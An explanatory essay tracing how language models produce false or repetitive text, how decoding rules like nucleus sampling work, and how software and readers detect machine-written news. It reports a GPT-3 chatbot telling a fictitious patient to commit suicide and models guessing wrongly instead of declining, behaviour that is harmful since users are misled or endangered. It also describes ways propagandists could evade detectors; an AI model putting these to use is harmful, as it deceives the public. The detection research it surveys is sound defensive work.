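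The researchers had direct evidence that language models could produce false or harmful text. In tests, GPT-3 had rated false claims as likely, and larger models had done worse. GPT-3 also favoured common words, for example answering "America" when the correct answer was an obscure town in Namibia. When medical practitioners tested a chatbot based on GPT-3, it told a fictitious patient to commit suicide.

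Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a model that is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it and stop noticing its mistakes. OpenAI had argued in 2020 that even rare errors would hold propagandists back. Both could be true, since a propagandist has a reason to check the output that a trusting user lacks.

Weidinger and colleagues warned that language models could also make deliberate disinformation cheaper, since a person could pick the best of hundreds of generated messages. A model could also hold personalised conversations, whereas people running existing campaigns often produced a small amount of fixed content and hoped it would spread. Weidinger and colleagues thought the biggest risk was arguably a false impression of majority opinion. They added that a model trained on recent text would be more useful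 to propagandists, who often exploit current events.

The evidence for this was less direct. A college student had used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a site where users vote on links, and few readers realised that a machine had written it. McGuffie and Newhouse had imitated extremist writing. Bots had flooded a US government consultation on internet regulation in 2017, and by one estimate they had posted about a fifth of the tweets about the 2016 US election and a third of those about the Brexit vote. But those bots came before GPT-2, so they showed that people wanted to fake public opinion and could already do it without a large language model. The other examples were demonstrations rather than real influence operations, so "anticipated" was a fair label.

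In 2014 the scientific publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew 120 computer-generated papers, which had been comparatively easy to spot. The DeepMind researchers expected that better models might make such fakes harder to find.

### Did company researchers see the danger before the public?

Fake content was a known problem before these researchers warned of it. "Fake news" had been a political issue since the 2016 US election, and by 2018 Americans connected it with AI when a survey raised the subject. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a June 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted eight months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Each person rated five of 13 possible problems with AI, chosen at random, on how likely they were to affect large numbers of people within ten years and how important they were to manage. The use of AI to spread fake and harmful content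 online ranked among the top four, alongside surveillance, cyber attacks and threats to data privacy.

The survey doesn't show that the public foresaw GPT-2, because it gave respondents a list of problems instead of asking them to name their own. The wording of this problem also covered forged videos and automated accounts as well as machine-written articles. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the media were covering the top four issues widely. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated all 13 problems as less important than other respondents did.

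Researchers were ahead of most people on the narrower point that language models could write the false text. Brundage and colleagues, most of whom worked outside OpenAI, had suggested it in February 2018, four months before the survey. A year later, GPT-2 still astonished people outside the field.

The warnings soon reached the press. GPT-3 attracted heavy coverage in 2020, and Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots* lists 34 selected stories and other items about the paper, 26 of which appeared before ChatGPT. The concerns were therefore public well before most people had used a chatbot. Many of the items were about the conflict at Google, however, and a list chosen by one of the paper's authors can't establish how many people were paying attention.

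People already worried about fake news, and the researchers explained how language models could make it worse. Text would become cheap to vary and personalise, and a model could mislead people who had asked it an honest question. Much of this drew on work from outside the companies. Bender and colleagues cited Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* on people's tendency to read meaning into text whether or not it is there. Academics had built Grover and shown that its fake news could pass as human-written. Company researchers saw new models early, but both the Google and DeepMind groups relied on McGuffie and Newhouse for evidence of what extremists could do with GPT-3.

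## Why early machine-written text looked artificial

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it admitted that the model sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. About half the model's attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, but it could do badly on technical or obscure subjects.

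Some of these faults came less from what GPT-2 had learned than from decoding, the rule for choosing each token. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave one of the larger versions of GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI had used the same opening to produce a much-admired sample. Under one decoding rule, the model credited the research to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name over and over. Under another, it turned the unicorns into cattle that said "Lunch, marge" and were called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

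### Why the most probable text goes in circles

The repetitive passage about the Mexican university came from beam search, which looks for the most probable text. It keeps several partial continuations at once (32 in this case) and returns the most probable one it finds. Greedy decoding, the simplest method of this kind, takes the most likely token at every step. Beam search suits translation, because the original sentence largely determines what comes next. When there are many ways to continue, as in a news story, both methods tend to produce repetitive text.

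Language models get stuck repeating phrases because of a feedback loop. Once a phrase has appeared, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, and each repetition raises that probability further. A rule that always picks the most likely token cannot escape this loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that repetition raised the probability in this way for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including randomly sampled ones.

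Widening the beam search to 64 or more continuations did not help, because GPT-2 then ended the text immediately after the unicorn prompt. Each extra token multiplies the probability of the whole text by a number below one, so an empty continuation can be more probable than any long one.

Newer models have the same feedback loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on models shrunk by removing parameters, describes a test with the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." The researchers fed a model several copies in a row and recorded the probability it gave each next word. The probabilities climbed quickly and levelled off once another repetition was nearly certain.

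Researchers still disagree about why repetition in a model's output makes further repetition more likely. One explanation is that the training text itself contains plenty of repetition. In 2023, a team trained copies of GPT-2 on collections of text that varied in repetitiveness and found that more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output. The other explanation is that parts of the trained network copy earlier text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the experiments on training text involved few models and a single training recipe, and that nobody had compared a broad group of independently trained models. Both explanations may be partly right, since other work suggests that repetition in the training text affects whether the copying parts form.

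### Why random choice produces nonsense

The talking cattle appeared because the model drew every token at random, in proportion to its probability. Most of the tokens drawn this way are sensible, but at any given point tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary do not fit, and each still has a small probability. If 40,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in four million, the model will pick one of them 1% of the time.

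A 1% risk sounds small, but a passage involves many choices. The probability that a 200-token passage contains at least one unsuitable token is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So about 87% of such passages would contain at least one bad token, and the average passage would contain two. A bad token can also damage the text that follows, because the model has to continue from a passage that includes it. When Holtzman and colleagues asked for a continuation of a report about stranded whales, this method produced text about a migration of "umidauda", apparently an invented kind of bird.

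Holtzman and colleagues called these many improbable tokens the "unreliable tail" of the model's probabilities. Each one is appropriately rare, but together they appear more often than they do in human writing.

### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Several decoding rules allow some randomness while avoiding most of the tail. Temperature changes the balance between likely and unlikely tokens. A model first gives each token i a raw score, uᵢ, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

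pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At a temperature T of 1, this formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. At a moderate temperature, every token still has some chance of being chosen, so the tail shrinks but doesn't disappear.

Top-k sampling removes it outright by keeping only the k most likely tokens. OpenAI used this rule for the samples it published with GPT-2. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, instead keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, p. Either way, the software then rescales the probabilities of the tokens in the set V that it has kept, so that they add up to 1 again:

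P′(x) = P(x) / Σ P(y), summing over every y in V

Tokens outside V get a probability of 0. The table works through an example with just five possible tokens.

| Token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.11 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

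The probabilities of tokens A, B and C add up to only 0.85, so the nucleus must also include D, which brings the total to 0.95. A's new probability is 0.50 divided by 0.95, or 0.53. With k = 2, the total is 0.70 and A's probability rises to 0.71.

The nucleus has the advantage of changing size from one step to the next. After "The capital of France is", a model might give a single token a probability of 0.95. A nucleus of 0.9 contains only that token, while k = 40 also keeps 39 poor alternatives, and rescaling makes each of them slightly more likely. After "She opened the door and saw a", hundreds of words would fit, but k = 40 excludes most of them. Lowering k therefore keeps nonsense out of some sentences but makes others bland.

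### How close each rule came to human writing

To compare the rules, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They measured the perplexity of each set of passages, which is how surprising the text is to the model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(xᵢ))

where P(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token in turn. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The researchers also counted passages that ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

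| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 continuations | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

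Human writing was far less predictable than the text the model rated most probable, but more predictable than text from unrestricted sampling. Nucleus sampling came closest to the perplexity of human writing. Top-k sampling with k = 640 was nearly as close and exactly matched the human rate of repetitive loops, but people seldom used values of k above 100. The more usual k = 40 produced text more predictable than human writing.

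The researchers also tested whether a program could separate human from machine text using readers' ratings of how typical a passage seemed and the probability the model had given it. A score of 1 means the program could not tell them apart. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, and top-k sampling scored 0.94 with k = 640 and 0.19 with k = 40. To get these scores, the researchers had to mix some of the discarded tokens back in. Without that adjustment, both methods scored close to 0, an early sign that software could detect machine text even when it satisfied readers.

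Holtzman and colleagues suggested that human writing is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. A writer who always chose the most predictable word would tell the reader nothing. They therefore doubted that larger models would stop repeating themselves if developers still trained them only to predict the next word.

### The mistakes that better sampling left behind

Nucleus sampling mostly got rid of loops and gibberish, but it could not give the model knowledge it lacked. In the whale example, GPT-2's text drifted from whales to birds even with nucleus sampling.

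In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) asked readers to mark the remaining mistakes. They took the first sentences of news articles from January 2020 and had several models write the next paragraph, always with nucleus sampling at 0.96 and a temperature of 1. They also included the journalists' original paragraphs. Ten trained crowd workers read each paragraph without knowing where it came from. They highlighted anything that seemed wrong, put it into one of ten categories and explained the problem. The full study, called Scarecrow, collected more than 41,000 highlighted passages from about 1,300 paragraphs.

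Eight of the categories are errors. "Needs Google" and "technical jargon" cover statements that may be true but that the reader cannot judge without help. The examples come from the researchers' guide to the categories.

| Category | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | Wrong, missing or extra words | Cats feel "emoticons" |
| Off-prompt | Strays from or contradicts the opening sentence | After an opening about record growth in China, the economy shrinks by 10% |
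| Redundant | Repeats words or ideas | "poor service or service that is bad" |
| Self-contradiction | Contradicts itself | A firm will furlough staff but not restrict their hours |
| Incoherent | Confusing in some other way | A father draws a map of cheese toast on toast |
| Bad math | Wrong sums or conversions | £1,000 equals $18,868 |
| Encyclopedic | A fact the reader knows is wrong | Justin Trudeau is prime minister of Japan |
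| Commonsense | Violates everyday knowledge | Nearly 100,000 astronauts live above the South Pole |
| Needs Google | The reader would have to look it up | An unfamiliar person holds a particular job |
| Technical jargon | The reader needs expertise | "photovoltaic" |

Text from larger models received fewer marks. The following averages are the total number of marks divided by the number of readings, and they include the "needs Google" and "jargon" marks.

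| Writer | Parameters | Marks per reader per paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 124 million | 4.6 |
| GPT-2, full version | 1.5 billion | 3.8 |
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 3.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.0 |
| Journalists | n/a | 2.9 |

The totals understate the gap between GPT-3 and the journalists, making them seem almost level. Human articles drew the most "needs Google" and "jargon" marks, because real news is full of particular names, dates and figures. Readers also flagged many things that were not wrong. One of the researchers checked a sample of 160 error marks, half on human articles and half on GPT-3 text from the decoding setting that had drawn the fewest marks. After adjusting for how common each category was, the researchers estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were justified, compared with 9% on human articles. The sample was small, but the difference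 is large enough to show that GPT-3 made many more real mistakes.

Incoherence, false facts and failures of common sense became less frequent from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but grammar, arithmetic and staying on the subject improved little. The smallest GPT-2 model contradicted itself less than most of the larger models. Dou and colleagues attribute this to how little of its writing made sense, since a text has to make clear statements before it can contradict them.

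Repetition became harder to locate in text from later models. The smallest GPT-2 repeated itself within a phrase, writing that dogs "are starting to start". GPT-3 was more likely to spend a paragraph restating one idea, such as that people should think about their task rather than their productivity. No single sentence in such a paragraph is wrong, but an editor would cut most of them.

Decoding still mattered at GPT-3's size. When it always took the likeliest token, readers marked more of its text as wrong than they did with the full GPT-2. Adding a frequency penalty turned the same rule into the best of all those tested. The penalty lowers a token's raw score each time the token appears:

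new score = old score − α × (number of earlier appearances)

With α set to 1, GPT-3's text drew about as many error marks as human writing, but the manual check showed that far more of the marks on GPT-3's text were justified.

### What post-training changed

GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 only continued whatever text they received. Later chatbots went through post-training, which made their next token much easier to predict. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. They calculated the uncertainty of each choice, averaged it over the text and converted it back into a number of options:

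branching factor = exp(average of −Σ p ln p)

The five-token example above has a branching factor of about 3.8. The factor would be 5 if all five tokens were equally likely and 1 if one were certain.

In tests on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, post-training cut the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible tokens, a decoding rule has little to discard, so the choice of rule matters less than it did for GPT-2.

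In ordinary chatbots, the narrower choice has mostly not brought back the old loops, even though greedy decoding also narrows the choice and did produce them. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found little looping in several models post-trained to follow instructions. Post-training must therefore have changed which text is most probable under the model, as well as how probable that text is. This is compatible with what Holtzman and colleagues expected in 2019, because developers had stopped relying on next-word prediction alone.

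Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model towards predictable patterns it had already learned. When they took a model without post-training and began its answer with words typical of a chatbot, such as "Sure", its branching factor (roughly, the number of plausible next words) also fell. Post-training makes a model's text less varied, and the words chatbots favour have since become another clue that text is machine-written.

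### Loops in current models

Severe looping has returned in reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave several open models problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if a long sequence of words appeared in it at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Harder problems caused more looping, and raising the temperature largely stopped it.

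Small models often learn from the output of larger ones that seldom loop, so size alone does not explain the problem. One such student looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation. A teacher might take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell the correct step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each a probability of 0.14. Going back is easy to learn, so its probability stays at 0.30. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, the student goes back every time.

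These loops can also be harder to prevent than GPT-2's. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) notes that a reasoning model can repeat the same argument in different words. Developers delete duplicate passages from training data partly to discourage repetition, but this does not address repetition that changes the wording.

Ordinary answers sometimes loop too. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes open models that repeated the same output until they reached their length limit, and others that kept numbering a list while giving the same answer in several entries. Penalizing repeated tokens reduced the problem in several cases, but a high penalty also damaged ordinary phrases, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". These failures occurred under particular settings, and someone generating an article can discard a copy that loops.

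### Contradictions and false facts

A contradiction is harder to spot when the conflicting statements are thousands of words apart. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find contradictions. One story set in Victorian London had a lady sending messages on her iPhone. In another, a patient was named Michael Johnson in his medical records and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

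The best models made few such mistakes. The reasoning version of GPT-5 averaged 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in every 88,000 words. The rate was 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.711 for the older GPT-4o. The worst model tested, LongAlign-13B, averaged about 3.7. An automatic checker probably misses some contradictions, so the true rates may be higher. Still, a good model has little opportunity to contradict itself in a news article of normal length.

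Longer stories contained more errors in total, but *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models made fewer errors per word in their longer stories. It still describes strong current models as prone to drift into inconsistency in long-form writing.

Factual errors have become less common too. OpenAI checked answers to ordinary ChatGPT users, with web browsing switched on, and found at least one major factual error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses and 4.8% of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5. An earlier reasoning model, o3, had major errors in 22.0% of its responses, so reasoning did not guarantee the improvement.

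Some of the progress comes from models declining to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about facts too obscure for them to know, and measured how often they gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-4.1 did so at least 98% of the time, and the small versions of GPT-5 only 3 to 4%. The small models are unlikely to know more of these facts than GPT-4.1, so the difference is probably due to how OpenAI trained them to respond when they don't know the answer. Google's small Gemma models still gave wrong answers 89 to 97% of the time.

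Newer models also make mistakes when researchers control all the facts. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with an artificial world. In a subset chosen because many models did badly on it, GPT-5.5 contradicted that world 17.1% of the time, compared with 31.1% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4-mini, a recent but smaller model, did worse than GPT-4o, at 34.1%.

The clearest sign of recent progress is the rise in scores on a test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Scores range from −100 to 100, with wrong answers subtracted from right ones and no penalty for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs the test, reported in November 2025 that the best models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, a version of Gemini 4 had the top score, 54, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), even though the firm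 had removed questions that had become too easy.

The models that know the most do not always guess the least. Another version of Gemini 4 had the lowest guessing rate, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score was 46, which implies it got about 22% wrong. Those questions are much harder than the facts in a typical news story. Still, a wrong date or job title in a fluent paragraph does not look odd the way a fire under water does, so most readers would notice it only if they looked it up.

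## Why fixing the visible faults left statistical traces

Top-k and nucleus sampling made GPT-2's writing more sensible by excluding unlikely tokens. People often use unlikely words, so text produced this way can contain too many common words and too few rare ones. Few readers notice the difference, but software can detect it by counting words.

### What readers miss and software catches

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues at Google and the University of Pennsylvania tested how well readers and software could detect text from GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They compared top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and sampling from all tokens. For each method, they collected 250,000 generated passages and 250,000 human ones, then dropped any shorter than 192 tokens. The human passages came from the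 same kind of web pages as GPT-2's training data, so a detector could not succeed just by noticing that one set was news and the other fiction.

The main detector was BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and the researchers trained a separate copy of it for each decoding rule. The readers were university students who had gone through ten examples as a group. The paper calls them "expert raters", which overstates their expertise, but untrained online workers had scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and the students on 192-token passages.

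| Decoding rule | BERT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Unrestricted | 79% | 71% |

Top-k text fooled the students most often and BERT least often. Ippolito and colleagues describe a general trend in which people detect generated text better, and software detects it worse, as the sampling rule allows more unlikely words. BERT's results fit that trend. The students' results fit it less well, because they did better on nucleus text than on unrestricted text, which has more unlikely words. However, the students saw only 50 generated passages per rule, and the researchers treat their results on those two kinds of text as equal.

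The students judged the text by its meaning. They identified one machine-written passage that drifted off topic and described Atlanta as the information hub of the nation's capital. When they mistook human writing for a machine's, it was often because of stray formatting left over from a web page.

BERT could use word frequencies instead. At the first word, the 500 most common tokens accounted for 80% of the probability under top-k sampling, while it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach 80% in human writing and under the other two rules. Even a crude program that counted words and ignored their order scored 79% on top-k text, compared with about 60% on text from the other two rules.

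Both BERT and the students detected machine-written text more accurately in longer passages. When the model wrote without a prompt, BERT's accuracy on text from nucleus and unrestricted sampling rose from 55% with two tokens to about 81% with 192. For text from top-k sampling, it passed 80% with only 16 tokens. The students tended to assume that a short passage was human-written and changed their minds as they read on.

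### When the decoding rule changes

Each copy of BERT did well on the kind of text it had trained on and often badly on the others. The copy trained on top-k text scored 57% on nucleus text and 44% on unrestricted text, the latter worse than a coin toss. The copy trained on unrestricted text scored 48% on top-k text.

This is probably because Holtzman and colleagues found top-k text more predictable than human writing, and unrestricted text less predictable. A detector trained to associate predictable wording with machines will therefore classify unrestricted text as human because of its odd words. Nucleus text falls between the two in predictability, and the copy trained on it scored 78 to 79% on both of the other kinds. Training on a mixture of all three also helped.

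*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) found the same weakness with a newer model and 37 decoding settings. Training the detector on a mixture brought accuracy to at least 95% on every setting, but accuracy fell to 72% when the human news articles in the test came from another source. The detector had apparently learned patterns specific to one collection of human writing as well as patterns in the machine's text.

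### GLTR colours each word by its rank

Readers might do better if they could see the statistics. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, presented a free tool from Harvard and IBM that displays them. It goes through a text one word at a time. At each position, a small version of GPT-2 reads the preceding words and ranks every possible next word by probability. GLTR finds where the word actually used comes in that ranking and colours it accordingly:

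- green if it is among the 10 most likely
- yellow if it is among the top 100
- red if it is among the top 1,000
- purple if it is lower still

OpenAI's unicorn story was mostly green and yellow, with very few red words and no purple ones. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple. The unicorn story was written by the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding, so the small public model was enough to detect text from the larger one. Across a wider set of texts, human writers used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machines did.

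Gehrmann and colleagues tried the tool on 35 students, who had 90 seconds to pick out the genuine texts from a set of five. Their accuracy was 54% without the colours and 72% with them. Every student did the round without colours first, then had a short tutorial, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

GLTR depends on the generator favouring likely words. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that forcing a model to use unlikely words would make its text less coherent, so it might fool fewer readers. In their tests, a simple program using GLTR's colour categories had an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher machine score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ippolito and colleagues got 0.52 to 0.56 with a similar four-way ranking. They attributed the difference to the human texts, since GLTR's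 came from children's books, newspapers and scientific abstracts, which differ from GPT-2's usual output in more than authorship. They also doubted that the colours would stay useful as generated text lost its statistical oddities.

### Grover as writer and detector

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover to find out what a propagandist could do with a model made for writing news. They trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Grover writes an article from details the user supplies, such as the publication, date and headline. Given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it would write a matching story.

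Online workers then rated 100 articles of each of four kinds: genuine news, Grover's news, propaganda written by people, and Grover's rewriting of that propaganda. On a three-point scale of trustworthiness, the propaganda scored 2.19 originally and 2.42 after Grover rewrote it. Grover's ordinary news still rated below the journalists'. The workers were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, a question that Zellers and colleagues say emphasises style. Grover had made the propaganda sound more like a newspaper, but the study did not test whether anyone would believe it.

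The researchers turned Grover into a detector by training an earlier snapshot of the model on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles. They did the same with other models. The table shows the accuracy of five of these detectors, each tested on the nucleus setting on which it had performed worst in preliminary checks.

| Detector | Parameters | Grover text, 1.5 billion | Grover text, 355 million | Grover text, 124 million |
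|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Grover | 355 million | 80% | 91% | 99% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70% | 77% | 88% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68% | 79% | 94% |

A Grover detector scored about 90% against a generator of its own size, less against a bigger one and more against a smaller one. The paper's summary reports 92% for Grover and 73% for the best alternative, although the detailed results put the alternative at 70%. This gap overstates Grover's advantage, because its detector had more than four times as many parameters as any rival. When both detectors had about 350 million parameters, Grover led GPT-2 by ten points on the hardest text.

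These figures also depend on the defender having thousands of articles from the generator. A platform facing a new propagandist would have few. Accuracy was around 78% with 16 to 256 examples from the largest Grover, plus articles from a smaller version.

Zellers and colleagues explained why decoding leaves a trace whichever rule the propagandist picks. Without any cut-off, the text drifts further from human writing the longer it runs. With a cut-off, the unlikely words are missing. Suppose each word in a human article has a probability p of falling inside the nucleus. The probability that all n words do so is

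pⁿ

At p = 0.96, the chance that a 200-token human passage would stay inside the nucleus throughout is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about one in 3,500, whereas every nucleus-sampled passage does. A detector can use this difference only if it can estimate fairly well which tokens the generator excluded. That may be why Grover, whose probabilities were almost the same as the generator's, did better than BERT. An intermediate cut-off made detection hardest but did not prevent it.

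Later measurements support the idea that people often choose words that a model's cutoff would exclude. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked human writing against five open models and found that about 18% of the tokens people chose were outside the model's top 10, and 8% were outside its top 50. The excluded tokens were mainly in words that carry content. In GPT-2, a top-10 rule excluded 42% of the tokens in content words and 12% of those in function words such as "the" and "of".

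The researchers also trained a simple detector on GPT-2's text alone, measuring only how predictable a text is and how varied its wording is. On five newer open models, including Llama 3.1, it had an average AUC of 0.95, almost as high as detectors trained on each of those models. The missing words are probably only part of the explanation. When Garcés Arias and colleagues switched to rules that excluded fewer human word choices, one model's text became much harder to detect, but the results for GPT-2 were mixed. Post-training can also leave a trace. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that its detector identified text from post-trained versions of a model more reliably than text from the original.

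### OpenAI's detectors

OpenAI published two detectors during the staged release of GPT-2. The first, by Clark, Radford and Wu, used only the words and pairs of words a text contained. On the full GPT-2 it was 93% accurate for top-k text and 74% accurate for unrestricted text. Top-k text had too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, presumably because a particular name is often not among the model's 40 most likely next choices.

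The second detector, released with the full model in November 2019, was about 95% accurate on the full model's text. It used RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in gaps and isn't designed to write. Like the Google team, Solaiman and colleagues found that accuracy depended on decoding. When they trained RoBERTa on top-k text from the full GPT-2, it scored 99% on other top-k text from that model and 50% on unrestricted text. When they trained it on nucleus text instead, it scored between 94 and 97% on every combination of model size and decoding rule they tried. It needed about 70 English words to reach 90%.

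RoBERTa also detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of similar size did. This partly contradicted Zellers and colleagues, who had argued that researchers needed access to generators because a generator was the best detector of its own output. They had compared their generator with BERT, while OpenAI compared GPT-2 with RoBERTa, so both results may be right. But OpenAI's result weakened the argument for releasing generators, since a developer can publish a large sample of a model's output, as OpenAI did in May 2019, without publishing the model.

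Both GLTR and OpenAI's RoBERTa detector were still in use five years later as points of comparison in *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors.

### Why 95% was not enough

In August 2019, the available detection methods had accuracies in the low to mid-90s percent. OpenAI said that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. It did not show how it arrived at those figures, but it expected that a detector would have to catch a good share of machine text with very few false positives. Because of the base-rate problem, the false positive rate must be especially low when machine text is rare.

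Laboratory scores also came from text that no one had tried to disguise. A real adversary could change the decoding rule, discard the most artificial-looking samples, or fine-tune the model. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its word-counting detector on top-k text fell from 93% to 70%, although about half of the drop was due to the shortness of reviews. OpenAI admitted that publishing the RoBERTa detector also carried a risk, because propagandists could use it to check their text before posting.

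OpenAI therefore wanted detectors combined with human judgement, public education and metadata, meaning information about how a text came to be posted. Without analysing the prose, a platform can see how long someone took to write a message, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom.

A weak detector can still be useful against a whole network of accounts. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover missed nearly all of the extremist text from their fine-tuned GPT-2 models but hardly ever flagged human writing. Solaiman and colleagues reasoned that if such a detector flagged even 1 or 2% of a network's posts, an investigator would have grounds for suspicion. That holds as long as the detector's false-positive rate is well below 1%.

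### The 2019 forecast

OpenAI predicted in November 2019 that larger models would be harder to detect. Its evidence came from the four sizes of GPT-2. With unrestricted sampling, the word-counting detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest model to 74% on the largest. With top-k sampling, it fell only from 97% to 93%. Changing the sampling method on the largest model therefore affected accuracy more than going from the smallest model to the largest.

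Detection also depended heavily on the detector's training data. When trained on nucleus-sampled text from the smallest GPT-2, RoBERTa scored 99% on that model's text but 79% on the largest model's. When trained on nucleus-sampled text from the largest model, it scored 96 to 97% on all four GPT-2 sizes. The forecast was therefore most worrying for anyone using a detector built for an old model to catch text from a new one.

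Solaiman and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason: no detector could tell a perfect imitation of human writing from the real thing. Schnell later expressed this limit as a formula. This reasoning assumes that developers would keep trying to imitate human writing as a whole, but a company that wants a helpful chatbot with a consistent manner has a different goal.

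## How well ordinary readers tell machine from human writing

The first surveys of GPT-2's readers asked whether they believed a story. OpenAI reported in 2019 that 72% of one group found GPT-2's news stories credible, compared with 83% for a *New York Times* article. These figures don't show how many readers would have recognised a machine's work if asked, because someone can find a story credible without wondering who wrote it.

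### The Cornell surveys of credibility

The figures came from OpenAI's research partners at Cornell. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) describe three experiments in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*. Brundage worked for OpenAI.

The first experiment used a *Times* report about a North Korean ambassador protesting at the American seizure of a cargo ship. Every generated story opened with the report's first one or two sentences, and GPT-2 wrote the rest. About 500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were recruited for each of three sizes of the model. Each person read one story, rated it on a four-step scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible", and said whether they would share it on social media. They were not asked whether a machine might have written it.

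The researchers had also chosen which stories to show. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, they wanted to imitate a propagandist with reasonable English and some spare time, so they threw out the stories with the most obvious language mistakes, factual errors and changes of subject. One rejected story mentioned "Kimi Jong Un" and then changed the subject to Easter cake. Some factual errors remained in the stories that readers saw. One story described a congressman as chairing a committee that does not exist, and another explained "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

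The 72% figure is therefore for GPT-2 with a human editor. An influence operation could realistically work this way, and Musser's cost formula assumes something like it, but a bot posting without supervision would probably have done worse.

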